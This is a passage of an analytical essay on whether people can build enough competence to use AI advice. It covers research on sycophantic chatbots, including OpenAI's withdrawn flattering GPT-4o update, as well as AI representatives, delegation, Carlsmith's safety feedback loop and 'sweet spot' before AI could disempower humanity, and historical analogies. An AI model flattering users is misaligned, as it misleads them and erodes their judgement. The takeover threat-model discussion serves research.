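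This is a strong reply to the circularity objection, because it requires good judgement from a few designers rather than from a whole society. But it gives those designers a lot of power. MacAskill observes that a handful of AI companies currently decide how AIs will use their discretion, and Wiblin adds that the decision may be made by a handful of people within those companies.

Wiblin also doubts that users would accept such an AI. Many people would find it creepy if an AI weighed their request against a plan to make them better people. They might refuse to use it if its developers' philosophical commitments were very different from their own.

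### The "Law of Conservation of Wisdom"

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a more general version of this argument in the online debate about gradual disempowerment. According to his "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", if people lack wisdom, an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences won't supply it. People may prefer not to upset the status quo or think too hard about a cherished belief, and an obedient AI will respect those preferences. An AI that keeps challenging its users may lose them. For example, if members of a religious community hear that an AI tends to talk people out of their faith, they can choose another.

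Byrnes offered the law as the pessimistic side of an argument with himself. The optimistic side is that people don't want bad things to happen, so if an AI warns them that something bad is coming, they will ask what they can do about it, and the AI will tell them. On this view, if somebody with such an AI still ends up miserable or dead, the AI wasn't really aligned with them.

Byrnes thinks this last inference fails because people's preferences conflict. A president might want full shops and also want never to hear that price controls empty them. No adviser can satisfy both wishes. One that keeps quiet is still doing something the president wants, even though the shops end up empty.

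The optimist can reply that the AI should give priority to the preferences people would endorse on reflection. It would then tell the president about the shops. Byrnes agrees that such an AI could make people wiser, but argues that the wisdom would come from the developers who set those priorities, so the law still holds. Byrnes also sees three difficulties with building it:

- People who are not yet wise decide which AIs to train and use.
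- Working out what someone would endorse on reflection may be a hard philosophical problem.
- An AI that sets out to change its users' minds may undermine their ability to correct it, so developers would need to get it right the first time.

Other participants disagreed about how serious these difficulties are. One worried that an AI that tried to develop a person's conflicting values could reach almost any conclusion, but conceded that existing AIs already do a lot of this, sometimes with surprisingly sensible results. Another thought that many supposed failures of wisdom were really conflicts between people's values, which no adviser could be expected to resolve.

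A third reply accepts that many people won't take good advice. If only 1% do, humanity might have a hundredth of the influence over the future that it could have had. But this would be a one-time loss rather than a continuing decline, and the people who listened could help others do the same.

Even if Byrnes is right about where the wisdom comes from, comparing it to a conserved quantity such as energy is misleading. A teacher can still read after teaching a child to read. Similarly, if one team works out when an AI should interrupt its user, the developer can build the answer into an AI that a billion people use.

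Given the law, the objection still applies, but to far fewer people. Somebody has to build a candid AI, somebody has to buy it, and its users have to put up with it. These people need to prefer candour even when it is unwelcome, but they don't need to know the answer to every question the AI will deal with.

### Do people prefer honest AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect users to favour honest models, which would give even AI companies that care only about profit a reason to build candid advisers. Recent experiments on sycophancy suggest that this incentive won't be so straightforward.

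In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 49% more often than other people did. In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

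Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar with politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made participants more extreme and more certain in their political views. They also tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as biased.

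The last result is the biggest problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation. People may sincerely want an honest adviser and still choose a flatterer, because an adviser who agrees with them seems honest.

But in the same experiments, people's views became more extreme mainly because of the one-sided choice of facts, whereas they mainly enjoyed the validation. Designers might therefore be able to build an adviser that keeps its users by being warm towards them while giving them the facts on both sides.

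People also dislike flattery when they notice it. In a 2024 experiment by María Victoria Carro, participants given a model that endorsed wrong answers to factual questions trusted it less than participants given the ordinary version trusted theirs. Yuan Sun and Ting Wang (2025) found that a neutral chatbot seemed more trustworthy when it changed its position to match the user's, but a complimentary one seemed less trustworthy when it did the same. Sycophancy may do the most damage when it is subtle and the user can't check the answer.

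OpenAI's experience shows both the commercial temptation to flatter users and its limits. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in trials liked it, and OpenAI released it. In August the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less sycophantic, but so many people complained that it soon restored the old model for paying customers. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A company can therefore overrule some of its customers, at least once most of them have switched to other models.

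Most of these experiments involve short conversations about people's quarrels or political opinions, where a flattered user faces no immediate consequences for being wrong. Someone choosing a tax adviser has a stronger reason to want accuracy, because the tax office will notice mistakes. The buyer and the user can also be different people. A parliament could choose a candid AI adviser for all ministers before any of them had a scheme to defend. A minister might dislike its advice but could not replace it with a more flattering one.

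### A representative for everyone

The "intelligence curse" is the worry that most people will lose their power once their labour is no longer valuable. To reduce this risk, Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes giving every person an aligned AI representative that is competitive with other AIs. It would not only advise its user but also pursue their interests itself, under their direction. For example, it could invest their savings as skilfully as other investors do, and notice when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy.

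Such a representative does most of the asking and recognising for its user. It can also act for them, but only where they have the power to act, so it can move their savings but can't change an election result by itself. The user can still give it orders, but they give up some control in practice because they may not understand everything it does.

Greenblatt's representatives would also point out when users seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards. Users could tell the AI to stop, which protects their freedom, but those who most need correction may be the first to do so. Still, as with the pension scheme, many people would probably keep the default.

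To keep the representatives loyal to their users, Greenblatt suggests requiring AI companies to let other firms customise their models. These firms could then compete to offer the AI that serves its user best. The AI companies would keep much of their profit but lose some control over the AI's character.

One commenter on the proposal argues that the help would come too late. While AI is still weak enough for the user's skill to matter, corporate legal teams and government departments will use it much better than a busy person with no expertise. By the time skill stops mattering, most people will already have lost their power. The same commenter fears that a government could require every representative to put obeying the law above serving its user, and then rewrite the law.

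Another commenter replies that the powerful are not a single group. Rival parties and companies want different things, and some would benefit from defending ordinary people's representatives. This makes the powerful less likely to dismantle the system together, but it doesn't address the point about skill. That depends on whether AI can make up for a user's lack of skill while ordinary people still have votes, savings and jobs to bargain with. Nobody knows how long that overlap would last.

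Kulveit doubts that giving everyone an AI representative would be enough, because a citizen might have a cheap model while a corporation or government ran a far stronger one. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, so the citizen has some chance of outwitting them. A cheap AI may have much less chance against the best one available.

Kulveit imagines that individuals have 60% of the agency in the world today, corporations 20% and states 20%. If AI made individuals ten times as effective, and corporations and states a hundred times as effective, individuals would have 600 units of agency out of 4,600, or about 13%. Each person would be far better advised than before, but individuals as a group would have lost most of their share of influence.

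Equally powerful models might not solve this either. A corporation's AIs can share information and pursue one strategy, while citizens' AIs serve people with different goals. Some readers of Kulveit's post are more optimistic. One proposes that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI and have these AIs debate in a vast parliament under fixed rules. Another expects representatives that share values to coordinate much better than human negotiators do.

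Kulveit still thinks representatives would help somewhat, but concludes that people also need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens. The parliament of AIs would need such a state too, since somebody would have to set up the parliament and protect its rules. Representatives can therefore make up for an individual's poor judgement much more easily than for bad institutions.

### Letting the AI decide

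Delegation removes all three steps from each decision. People only have to decide what to delegate, to which AI, and when to take it back.

Designing AI to need less wisdom from its users works best when people can count the results. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that supporters of handing over decisions often cite self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. A regulator who understood the statistics could then protect millions of drivers who had never looked at them, so in cases like this only a few people need the competence to judge the AI.

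For decisions such as how to share out wealth, there is no accident rate to compare, and people face the novice-expert problem again when they choose which AI to trust. Taking decisions back from AI may also get harder. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five, ten or twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. After delegating these matters for a generation, people might not notice a problem, let alone know how to fix it.

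In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about delegating authority to AI. According to Mills, who cited people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also listed past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

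Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that people should have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro describes the post, in which Amodei argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He also said the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that Amodei thinks neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination.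 Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

Axios stood by its original report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

Amodei, Wang and Altman all publicly reject letting AI govern. If they mean it, delegation can't fully answer the circularity objection, because people will still need the competence to decide what society should aim for and which tasks to hand over.

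The line between performing a task and governing is also hard to draw in practice. An AI given the task of balancing the electricity grid may have to make a political decision within seconds. If a cold snap leaves too little power for everyone, it has to cut off some districts before others, and it will have to choose the order itself unless the minister has set it beforehand.

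## Can partial competence build on itself?

People will need some competence to use even well-designed AI. The bootstrapping reply is that a little competence is enough to start, because each small gain lets a society use help it couldn't have used before.

Competence doesn't have to improve everywhere at once. One careful developer or good regulator could start, as long as others can copy what works.

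### The safety feedback loop

Carlsmith describes a process of this kind for AI safety. Suppose that AI systems fall on a single scale of capability, and that a developer has built systems up to level 4 and could safely build them up to level 5. The process then works as follows:

1. The developer puts its level-4 systems to work on safety. They look for flaws in its monitoring software, test new models for dangerous abilities and help to secure its computers.
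2. Some of this work succeeds, and the developer can now safely build systems up to level 6.
3. The developer builds a level-5 system, which is comfortably within the new limit.
4. The level-5 system does the same kinds of work better and raises the limit again.

Carlsmith calls this the AI safety feedback loop. It has to start while AI is useful but not yet dangerous, and it competes with another loop, in which developers use AI to make AI more capable. Developers can keep AI's capabilities within the safe limit by raising that limit quickly or by holding back on making AI more capable. But if they hold back for long, the safety loop slows down too, because they have no better AI to use for safety work.

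The loop still depends on uptake, because the developer has to use what its AI finds, but some of the AI's work improves uptake. If AI makes tests for dangerous abilities more reliable, executives have better grounds for believing the next warning. The first round also requires only fairly ordinary competence. A company that can tell whether a reported bug is real can benefit from an AI that finds bugs, even if its leaders are unwise about most other things.

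Competence could also decline with each round of AI help. Carlsmith warns that relying on AI, even AI that behaves as intended, might leave people with a weaker understanding of the world. If a company's staff stop testing models themselves, they may slowly lose the ability to judge the tests that AI runs for them, which would make them less able to use its help later.

### Many small gains

The bootstrapping reply fits Carlsmith's aim of improving the odds at the margin. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AI safety problem is easy, a 40% chance that it is moderately hard and a 20% chance that it is very hard. If people's chances of keeping control in these cases are 90%, 40% and 5%, their overall chance is

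0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.53

Better tests that raise the middle figure from 40% to 50% also raise the total to 57%, even if they don't help with the hardest version of the problem.

Some AI safety plans look instead for a "pivotal act", a single action, taken with the help of AI, that drastically improves the situation. A society would need great competence to choose and carry out such an act. Carlsmith thinks the idea misleads people about what success requires, because many actions by many people can add up to the same improvement, a point he credits to Christiano. For example, ten measures that each remove 5% of the remaining risk together remove about 40% of the original risk, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

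This sum assumes that each measure works without the others, but some don't. Ten better ways of detecting a secret AI project achieve little if no government will act on the results. Small gains are therefore a better answer to the objection when a society has many separate problems to fix than when everything depends on one ability it lacks, such as restraint.

### Tools that need nobody's permission

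Starting something useful is also easier than stopping something dangerous. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains that if one developer gives up a profitable technology, another may step in, whereas a single team can create a useful tool without anyone else's agreement. Suppose ten companies decide independently. If each has a 90% chance of refraining from a dangerous project, the chance that all ten refrain is 35%. If each has a 10% chance of building a helpful tool, the chance that at least one builds it is 65%.

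In Forethought's main paper on these tools, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to speed them up. A small group could collect examples of past mistakes to train AIs that help people avoid bad decisions, or write a test that shows which negotiation tools work best. This might speed up a tool by only weeks or months if companies already want to sell it, and by longer if it has little commercial appeal. A newer model may also make the work obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt still think short gains can matter, because a tool that is ready a few months sooner may arrive before the danger it protects against.

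However, someone who builds a tool without permission still has to get people to use it. A ministry can start using an AI forecaster on its own, but a negotiation tool is useless until both sides accept it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore also recommend better interfaces, a trusted brand and early work with the institutions that will need the tools. Early users can also help by showing that a tool is valuable, which gives others more reason to adopt it or invest in it.

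Web encryption spread in this way, though the tool involved no AI. Encryption stops eavesdroppers from reading or altering data sent between a website and its visitors. Until 2015, a site owner who wanted it usually had to buy a digital certificate, install it and remember to renew it. People from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan then launched Let's Encrypt, which issued certificates automatically and for free.

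At first, site owners had to seek it out. In April 2016 WordPress.com used it to turn on encryption for all the custom web addresses it hosted, so their owners no longer had to know what a certificate was. The encrypted share of pages loaded by Firefox users rose from about 40% in late 2015 to about 80% in early 2020. By July 2018 enough sites used encryption for Google's Chrome browser to mark all the rest "not secure". A few years earlier that label would have appeared on most pages, and people would probably have learned to ignore it.

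Each stage made the next one possible, and nobody had to negotiate a treaty. But the founders needed an established company, IdenTrust, to vouch for their certificates, which browsers did not yet recognise. Let's Encrypt also made its users safer without requiring them to give anything up or change their minds. Following advice to postpone a profitable launch would require much more of a company.

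### Salt water in the wells

Nobody has yet seen a whole society use AI advice to build its own competence. But scholars writing about water, aid and public administration have described similar circular problems, and there are decades of evidence on what happened in those fields. They did not make the comparison with AI.

One of these circles concerns how institutions begin. Farmers who share a water supply may all gain from rules that limit its use, but somebody has to spend years negotiating them. Those who did no work benefit too, so each farmer would rather leave the negotiating to the others. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Bates argued that a new institution is therefore "subject to the very incentive problems it is supposed to resolve". This is a second-order collective action problem. Enforcing the rules raises another, because punishing a cheat burdens the person who does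 it and helps everybody else.

Bates found it deeply puzzling that people create institutions. Elinor Ostrom (1990) answered in *Governing the Commons* with a detailed history of groundwater in Los Angeles, where she had attended water users' meetings as a researcher.

Much of the city stands on layers of sand and gravel that hold water. Cities, companies and landowners were pumping it out faster than rain could replace it. California law gave rights to people who pumped continuously, but left it unclear whose rights would prevail in a shortage. Lawyers therefore told their clients to pump what they needed and defend it in court later. Falling water levels raised everyone's pumping costs, and seawater began to enter wells near the coast.

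The first agreement came in the Raymond Basin, a small inland area where the city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 producers combined. Pasadena had so much at stake that it spent years refilling the basin at its own expense. By the 1930s it no longer wanted to subsidise its neighbours, and after failing to negotiate a voluntary cut in pumping, it sued them. The court asked a state agency to study the basin, and in 1943 the agency reported that users were taking about a third more water than the basin could replace.

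Everyone now had the same facts, and the lawsuit gave them a reason to compromise. Landowners and water companies each stood to lose heavily if the judge favoured the other side. Within six months all but two of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut their pumping by the same proportion. (It helped that one lawyer represented 16 of them.)

The West Basin was harder because it lay on the coast and had about 500 producers, none of them dominant. When wells by the sea turned salty in the early 1940s, many users further inland thought the problem was local. Nine coastal cities arranged a study with federal and county agencies, and in 1944 the study showed that seawater threatened the whole basin. The main producers then formed an association that charged modest fees, shared technical studies with its members and sent them a weekly newsletter.

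Three producers sued in 1945, hoping to repeat the Raymond Basin settlement. Another state study recommended limiting pumping to 30,000 acre-feet a year, but users were pumping 90,000 by 1952. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) Even users who wanted cuts rejected one this large, because they could not have supplied their customers. The association's engineers calculated that everyone could manage a cut of 25% to 30%. Its negotiators drafted a temporary agreement under which nobody had to cut until users with at least 80% of the rights had signed, so no company had to risk cutting first. Enough had signed by November 1954.

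The city of Hawthorne refused to sign and saved at least $100,000 by pumping more than its share. The court's final judgment in 1961 bound Hawthorne too, and the city obeyed after losing its appeal.

Users of the neighbouring Central Basin watched all this and copied it. They formed an association, hired engineers and largely settled the terms before going to court.

| Basin | Producers involved | Lawsuit filed | Court approved final settlement | Approximate cost |
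|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond | 32 | 1937 | 1944 | $300,000 |
| West | 500 | 1945 | 1961 | $3 million |
| Central | 750 | 1962 | 1965 | $450,000 |

The Central Basin had the most users but settled fastest, partly because it had a tested model to follow. Users in the West and Central basins also got the state to create a public body that taxes pumping to pay for refilling both basins. A line of wells along the coast now injects fresh water to keep out seawater.

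Ostrom replies to Bates that an institution can be built in small steps, each of which changes what it is in people's interest to do next, whereas he pictured one enormous step. A user who would never pay to rescue the whole basin may still pay a small fee for a newsletter or a share of a study. The study may then make an agreement to cut back look worthwhile, and once others have agreed, a user has less to fear from doing the same.

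The history is strong evidence against a vicious circle, but the water users didn't start from nothing. California provided working courts, paid part of the costs of litigation and monitoring, and let local groups create new public bodies. The users could also replace some of their groundwater with Colorado River water. Ostrom grants that similar people under a different political system might have failed. Even in California, users in San Bernardino County tried the same methods over a wider region and were still taking too much water when she wrote.

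The users' success was also slow and incomplete. According to the state study, overuse of the West Basin began in 1920, four decades before the final judgment. That judgment still allowed them to pump about twice as much water as nature could replace, so they needed the artificial refilling as well. But the users benefited from the study's recommendation even though they cut pumping by much less than it called for, and water levels still rose in most of the basin.

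### Does aid help only countries that are well run?

Foreign aid resembles AI help more closely, because it comes from outside and the recipient's government has a large say in how to use it. Burnside and Dollar (2000) concluded in *Aid, policies, and growth* that aid raises growth in developing countries with good policies and has little effect in those with bad ones. If so, the countries that most need better government benefit least from aid, which would fit the circularity objection.

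In an earlier working paper with the same title, Burnside and Dollar (1997) describe a circular problem in which a poor country grows slowly because it saves and invests little, and has little to save because it grows slowly. In their simple model, a one-off gift worth about 15% of national income raises annual growth from 0.35% to 1.35%. If the government distorts the economy with a 40% tax on output, the same gift raises growth only from 0.2% to about 0.8%. So in theory, bad policy reduces the benefit of aid but doesn't eliminate it.

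They then looked at 56 developing countries over six four-year periods from 1970 to 1993. They combined each country's budget balance, inflation and openness to trade into a policy score and estimated an equation of this form:

growth = b₁ × aid + b₂ × policy + b₃ × (aid × policy) + other factors

The third term tests whether aid works better under good policy. Extra aid worth 1% of national income changes annual growth by b₁ + b₃ × policy percentage points. In one of the main published estimates, b₁ was −0.02 and b₃ was 0.19. By that estimate, the extra aid would barely change growth in a country with a policy score of 0, but would add about 0.55 percentage points a year in a country with a score of 3.

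In *New Data, New Doubts*, Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2003) applied the same method to a larger dataset. They returned to the original sources, filled in missing figures and extended the period to 1997, which increased the sample from 275 observations in 56 countries to 356 in 62. The table gives their estimates of b₃ after removing a few extreme cases, as the original study did.

| Data | Observations | b₃ | Statistically significant? |
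|---|---|---|---|
| Burnside and Dollar's original | 270 | 0.19 | Yes |
| New data, original countries and years | 268 | 0.34 | Yes |
| New data, all countries, original years | 291 | −0.08 | No |
| New data, all countries, 1970–97 | 345 | −0.15 | No |

The result survived corrections to the data but disappeared when Easterly and colleagues added about two dozen observations from the same years. A finding this fragile can't support a general rule about who benefits from help. Easterly and colleagues concluded only that economists should be less confident that aid works wherever policy is good, not that aid doesn't work.

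In a reply also called *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, Burnside and Dollar (2004) studied a new set of 124 countries in the 1990s, using a broader measure of institutional quality. Aid was again associated with faster growth where institutions were better, and they found no evidence that it helped equally everywhere. They also doubted that comparisons between countries could settle the question, because the number of countries is limited and researchers can always find some version of the equation in which the effect disappears.

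Help can build on itself only if it leaves the recipient better able to use more help. For bootstrapping, the dispute about growth therefore matters less than whether aid improves recipients' policies and institutions, and there is more agreement on that question. Burnside and Dollar's 1997 paper found no systematic effect of aid on policy, good or bad. In Ghana, aid and good policy increased together, while in Zambia policy got steadily worse between 1970 and 1993 as aid kept rising. Burnside and Dollar's 2004 paper reports that researchers on the left, right and centre agree that traditional aid has not systematically improved institutions.

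Decades of large-scale aid did not, on average, improve recipients' policies, and this is some of the best evidence for the circularity objection. But improving policy was often not the donors' main aim. Individual governments in particular gave aid partly for strategic reasons, so the average includes a lot of money that nobody expected to lead to reform. Money is also easier to divert than advice. A government can use aid to free up its own funds for something else, but it can't easily put a warning about a faulty grid system to another use.

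### The look of a working state

Some donors tried to improve government directly by training officials, rewriting laws and setting up new agencies. In *Capability Traps?*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) argue that many states still have very little ability to carry out their own policies. At the pace they estimate, countries such as Haiti, Afghanistan and Liberia would need decades to match India's administrative capability and hundreds or even thousands of years to match Singapore's.

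Such figures extend a slow trend far into the future, so they are more useful for showing how little progress these states were making than for forecasting. Some governments improve much faster. South Korea, for example, depended heavily on American aid in the 1950s and later became a donor.

Pritchett and colleagues describe two mechanisms by which a weak state can go on receiving help without getting stronger. They don't try to explain why each state is weak, which depends on its history and politics. The first mechanism is "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one without doing the same work. For example, a government might create an anti-corruption agency that has a modern law, a new office and a strategic plan but never prosecutes anyone important. Donors can see the law and the office and may reward the government for them. The agency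 then has little reason to take on the difficult and dangerous part of its job.

The other mechanism is "premature load bearing", which means giving a weak organisation more work than it can handle. Suppose an office can carry out ten reforms properly in a year and donors persuade it to start forty. Each gets a quarter of the attention it needs, most of them fail, and the best staff may leave, so the office may end the year less capable than it began. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) adds that unrealistic expectations can prevent local learning and undermine the political support that reform depends on.

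AI advice could set off both mechanisms. A ministry can ask an AI to write an excellent risk assessment and file it without reading it, which makes mimicry easier than ever. An AI could also produce forty well-designed reforms as easily as ten, and an ambitious minister might announce them all. In the threshold model, unused advice is only wasted, but through these mechanisms even good advice can make the people who receive it less competent.

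An adviser that understood the ministry could try to avoid this by recommending two reforms at a time and asking what happened to the last two. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend something close to this in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*. They think a government should begin with a particular local problem, try something, see whether it works and adjust, instead of importing a complete model from abroad. They also think that receiving money and approval regardless of whether performance gets better weakens the drive to improve.

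The 2010 paper accepts copying in some cases, agreeing that everyone should have access to effective low-cost vaccines without each country having to invent its own. Its doubts are about copying services such as schools and clinics, which depend on thousands of officials using their judgement every day. An AI that discovers a vaccine can therefore help a badly run country much more easily than an AI that designs a health service.

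### Why the water users succeeded

Both California's water users and the weakest states received plenty of outside support, so a lack of it does not explain the failures. California mostly helped pay for steps that the users had chosen themselves, such as a study or a monitor. The users negotiated the cuts and could replace a monitor they disliked. Donors to the weakest states more often chose the reform themselves and then looked for signs that the government had adopted it.

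The water users could also see quickly whether their reforms were working. They could check whether wells were getting saltier or water levels were rising, and an official monitor published every producer's withdrawals each year. When the Moneta Water Company took more than its share, the monitor described this in an annual report, and the company soon began to comply. It may take much longer to find out that a new anti-corruption agency is doing nothing, especially if the people who run it also report on its progress.

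The first steps were small and benefited those who took them. Pasadena and the coastal cities acted first because they had the most to lose, and their studies were useful to them even before anyone agreed to a cut. Let's Encrypt's early users likewise got safer websites whether or not anyone followed. By contrast, an honest official in a badly run ministry may make powerful enemies by enforcing the law, while the benefits go to the public.

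These are only a few cases, and the conditions tend to occur together, so nobody can tell how much each condition matters. But the cases suggest where AI help is most likely to build on itself. A company that uses AI to find flaws in its own software can start with one program, see within days whether the flaws are real, and benefit even if its rivals do nothing. If a government asks AI whether a policy will weaken voters' influence over thirty years, it gets no early sign that the answer was right, and the ministers who act on it may lose power by doing so.

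A pause in AI development has no obvious first step that is worth taking on its own, but developers could use the West Basin's temporary agreement as a model. They could sign a promise to pause that binds nobody until companies with 80% of the world's advanced computing power have signed. Early signers would then give up little, and each signature would make the next company more confident that the pause would happen.

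The remaining 20% would be more dangerous than Hawthorne was. The city's extra pumping lowered its neighbours' water levels over several years, and a court eventually stopped it. A developer that stayed out of a pause could do irreversible damage much sooner, and no court has authority over every country where it might work.

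## Will competence rise faster than the demands on it?

The West Basin's water users went to court in 1945 and got their final judgment in 1961. They had those sixteen years because seawater moves slowly through sand and gravel. If the salt had reached every well by 1950, the same engineers and lawyers would have negotiated an equally good agreement too late to save the basin.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare fitting a century of progress into a decade to a version of 1925 to 2025 in which technology arrived on schedule but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers could help people use the time better, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains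 and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI is capable enough to radically improve safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint, if people can get it to do the work. During this period, AI must also have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

If developers can pause for only a limited time, the sweet spot is a good time to do it. A six-month pause then gives people as much time to think as an earlier one would, plus six months of work from very capable AIs. Carlsmith doesn't find this decisive, because early pauses might make later ones easier by giving people practice, and because a promise to race to the brink and then stop invites doubts about whether anyone will stop.

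A simple formula shows how much the length of this period depends on speed. Let U be the level at which AI becomes useful enough, D the level at which it becomes too dangerous, v the speed at which AI improves and r the speed at which safety work raises D. As long as v is greater than r, the sweet spot lasts for

T = (D − U) ÷ (v − r)

Suppose U and D start two levels apart, AI gains one level a year, and safety work raises D by half a level a year. The sweet spot then lasts four years. If the pace of AI progress doubles and safety work stays the same, it lasts sixteen months. If the pace of safety work doubles as well, it lasts two years. If safety work raises D as fast as AI improves, AI never reaches the dangerous level, which is the hope behind the safety feedback loop.

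Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt that people will benefit from a sweet spot. There may not be one, because AI might become able to overpower people before it can help them much. Progress may be so fast that the sweet spot ends almost at once. People may fail to get useful work out of the AIs, or may not realise they are in the sweet spot. Companies may devote too little of their AI labour to safety during this period.

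Different kinds of help may also become available at different times. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help with coordination before it can help with alignment research. Recent tests suggest that help requiring good judgement may come relatively late. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were strongest at tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer.

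This order is unfortunate because coding speeds up AI development, while safety work also needs good tests and sound judgement about arguments. But AI that can't design a useful evaluation may still save researchers months of work building and running one.

The circularity objection assumes an aligned AI, which wouldn't try to disempower anyone. Even so, people would have a limited time to use its help, from when AI could improve important decisions until somebody used AI to do something irreversible, such as seizing permanent control of a government.

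### Problems that can't wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out when it is a mistake to leave a problem for aligned superintelligence to solve. Their conditions include the following:

- The problem arrives before the help does. AI may disrupt public reasoning before it can help governments deal with the disruption.
- The opportunity to act closes early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, so good advice in 2030 might come too late to affect the rules.
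- Institutions need a long lead time. Politicians usually serve for years, so voters who want responsible leaders during an intelligence explosion may have to elect them before it starts.
- People will agree only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might promise in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, but the winner of a race would have little reason to make that promise afterwards.

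The last condition depends on how the two countries feel about risk. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning everything and China has a 20% chance. They could instead agree to split the benefits 80 to 20, which on average gives each country the same share as the race. But most people would prefer a guaranteed fifth of an enormous fortune to a one-in-five chance of all of it. If each country values a share x at √x, the comparison is as follows:

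| | Value of racing | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |
| China | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |

Both countries do better by signing. Once the United States has won, however, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is still worth only 0.89. A superintelligent diplomat could draft a better treaty at that point, but it couldn't bring back the uncertainty that made both sides want one. (Making the promise credible beforehand would also be very hard, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge.)

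A society well above the threshold for bootstrapping can still fail in any of these ways. Other problems can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. Governments could also postpone some problems, for example by agreeing not to send settlers' probes beyond the Solar System until they have used superintelligence to think about how to share what lies there.

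### How fast is AI improving?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, discloses how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of their training. The data allow a rough comparison of speeds. The measure is loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the piece of text that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

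*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gives to the right continuation used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

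Neither percentage shows how much more useful or dangerous the models have become. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the underlying measure differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, which this kind of loss leaves out. The old trend therefore understates how fast AI was already improving, and the sevenfold figure probably overstates the acceleration.

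The jump may also be a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss may soon fall more slowly again. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test data.

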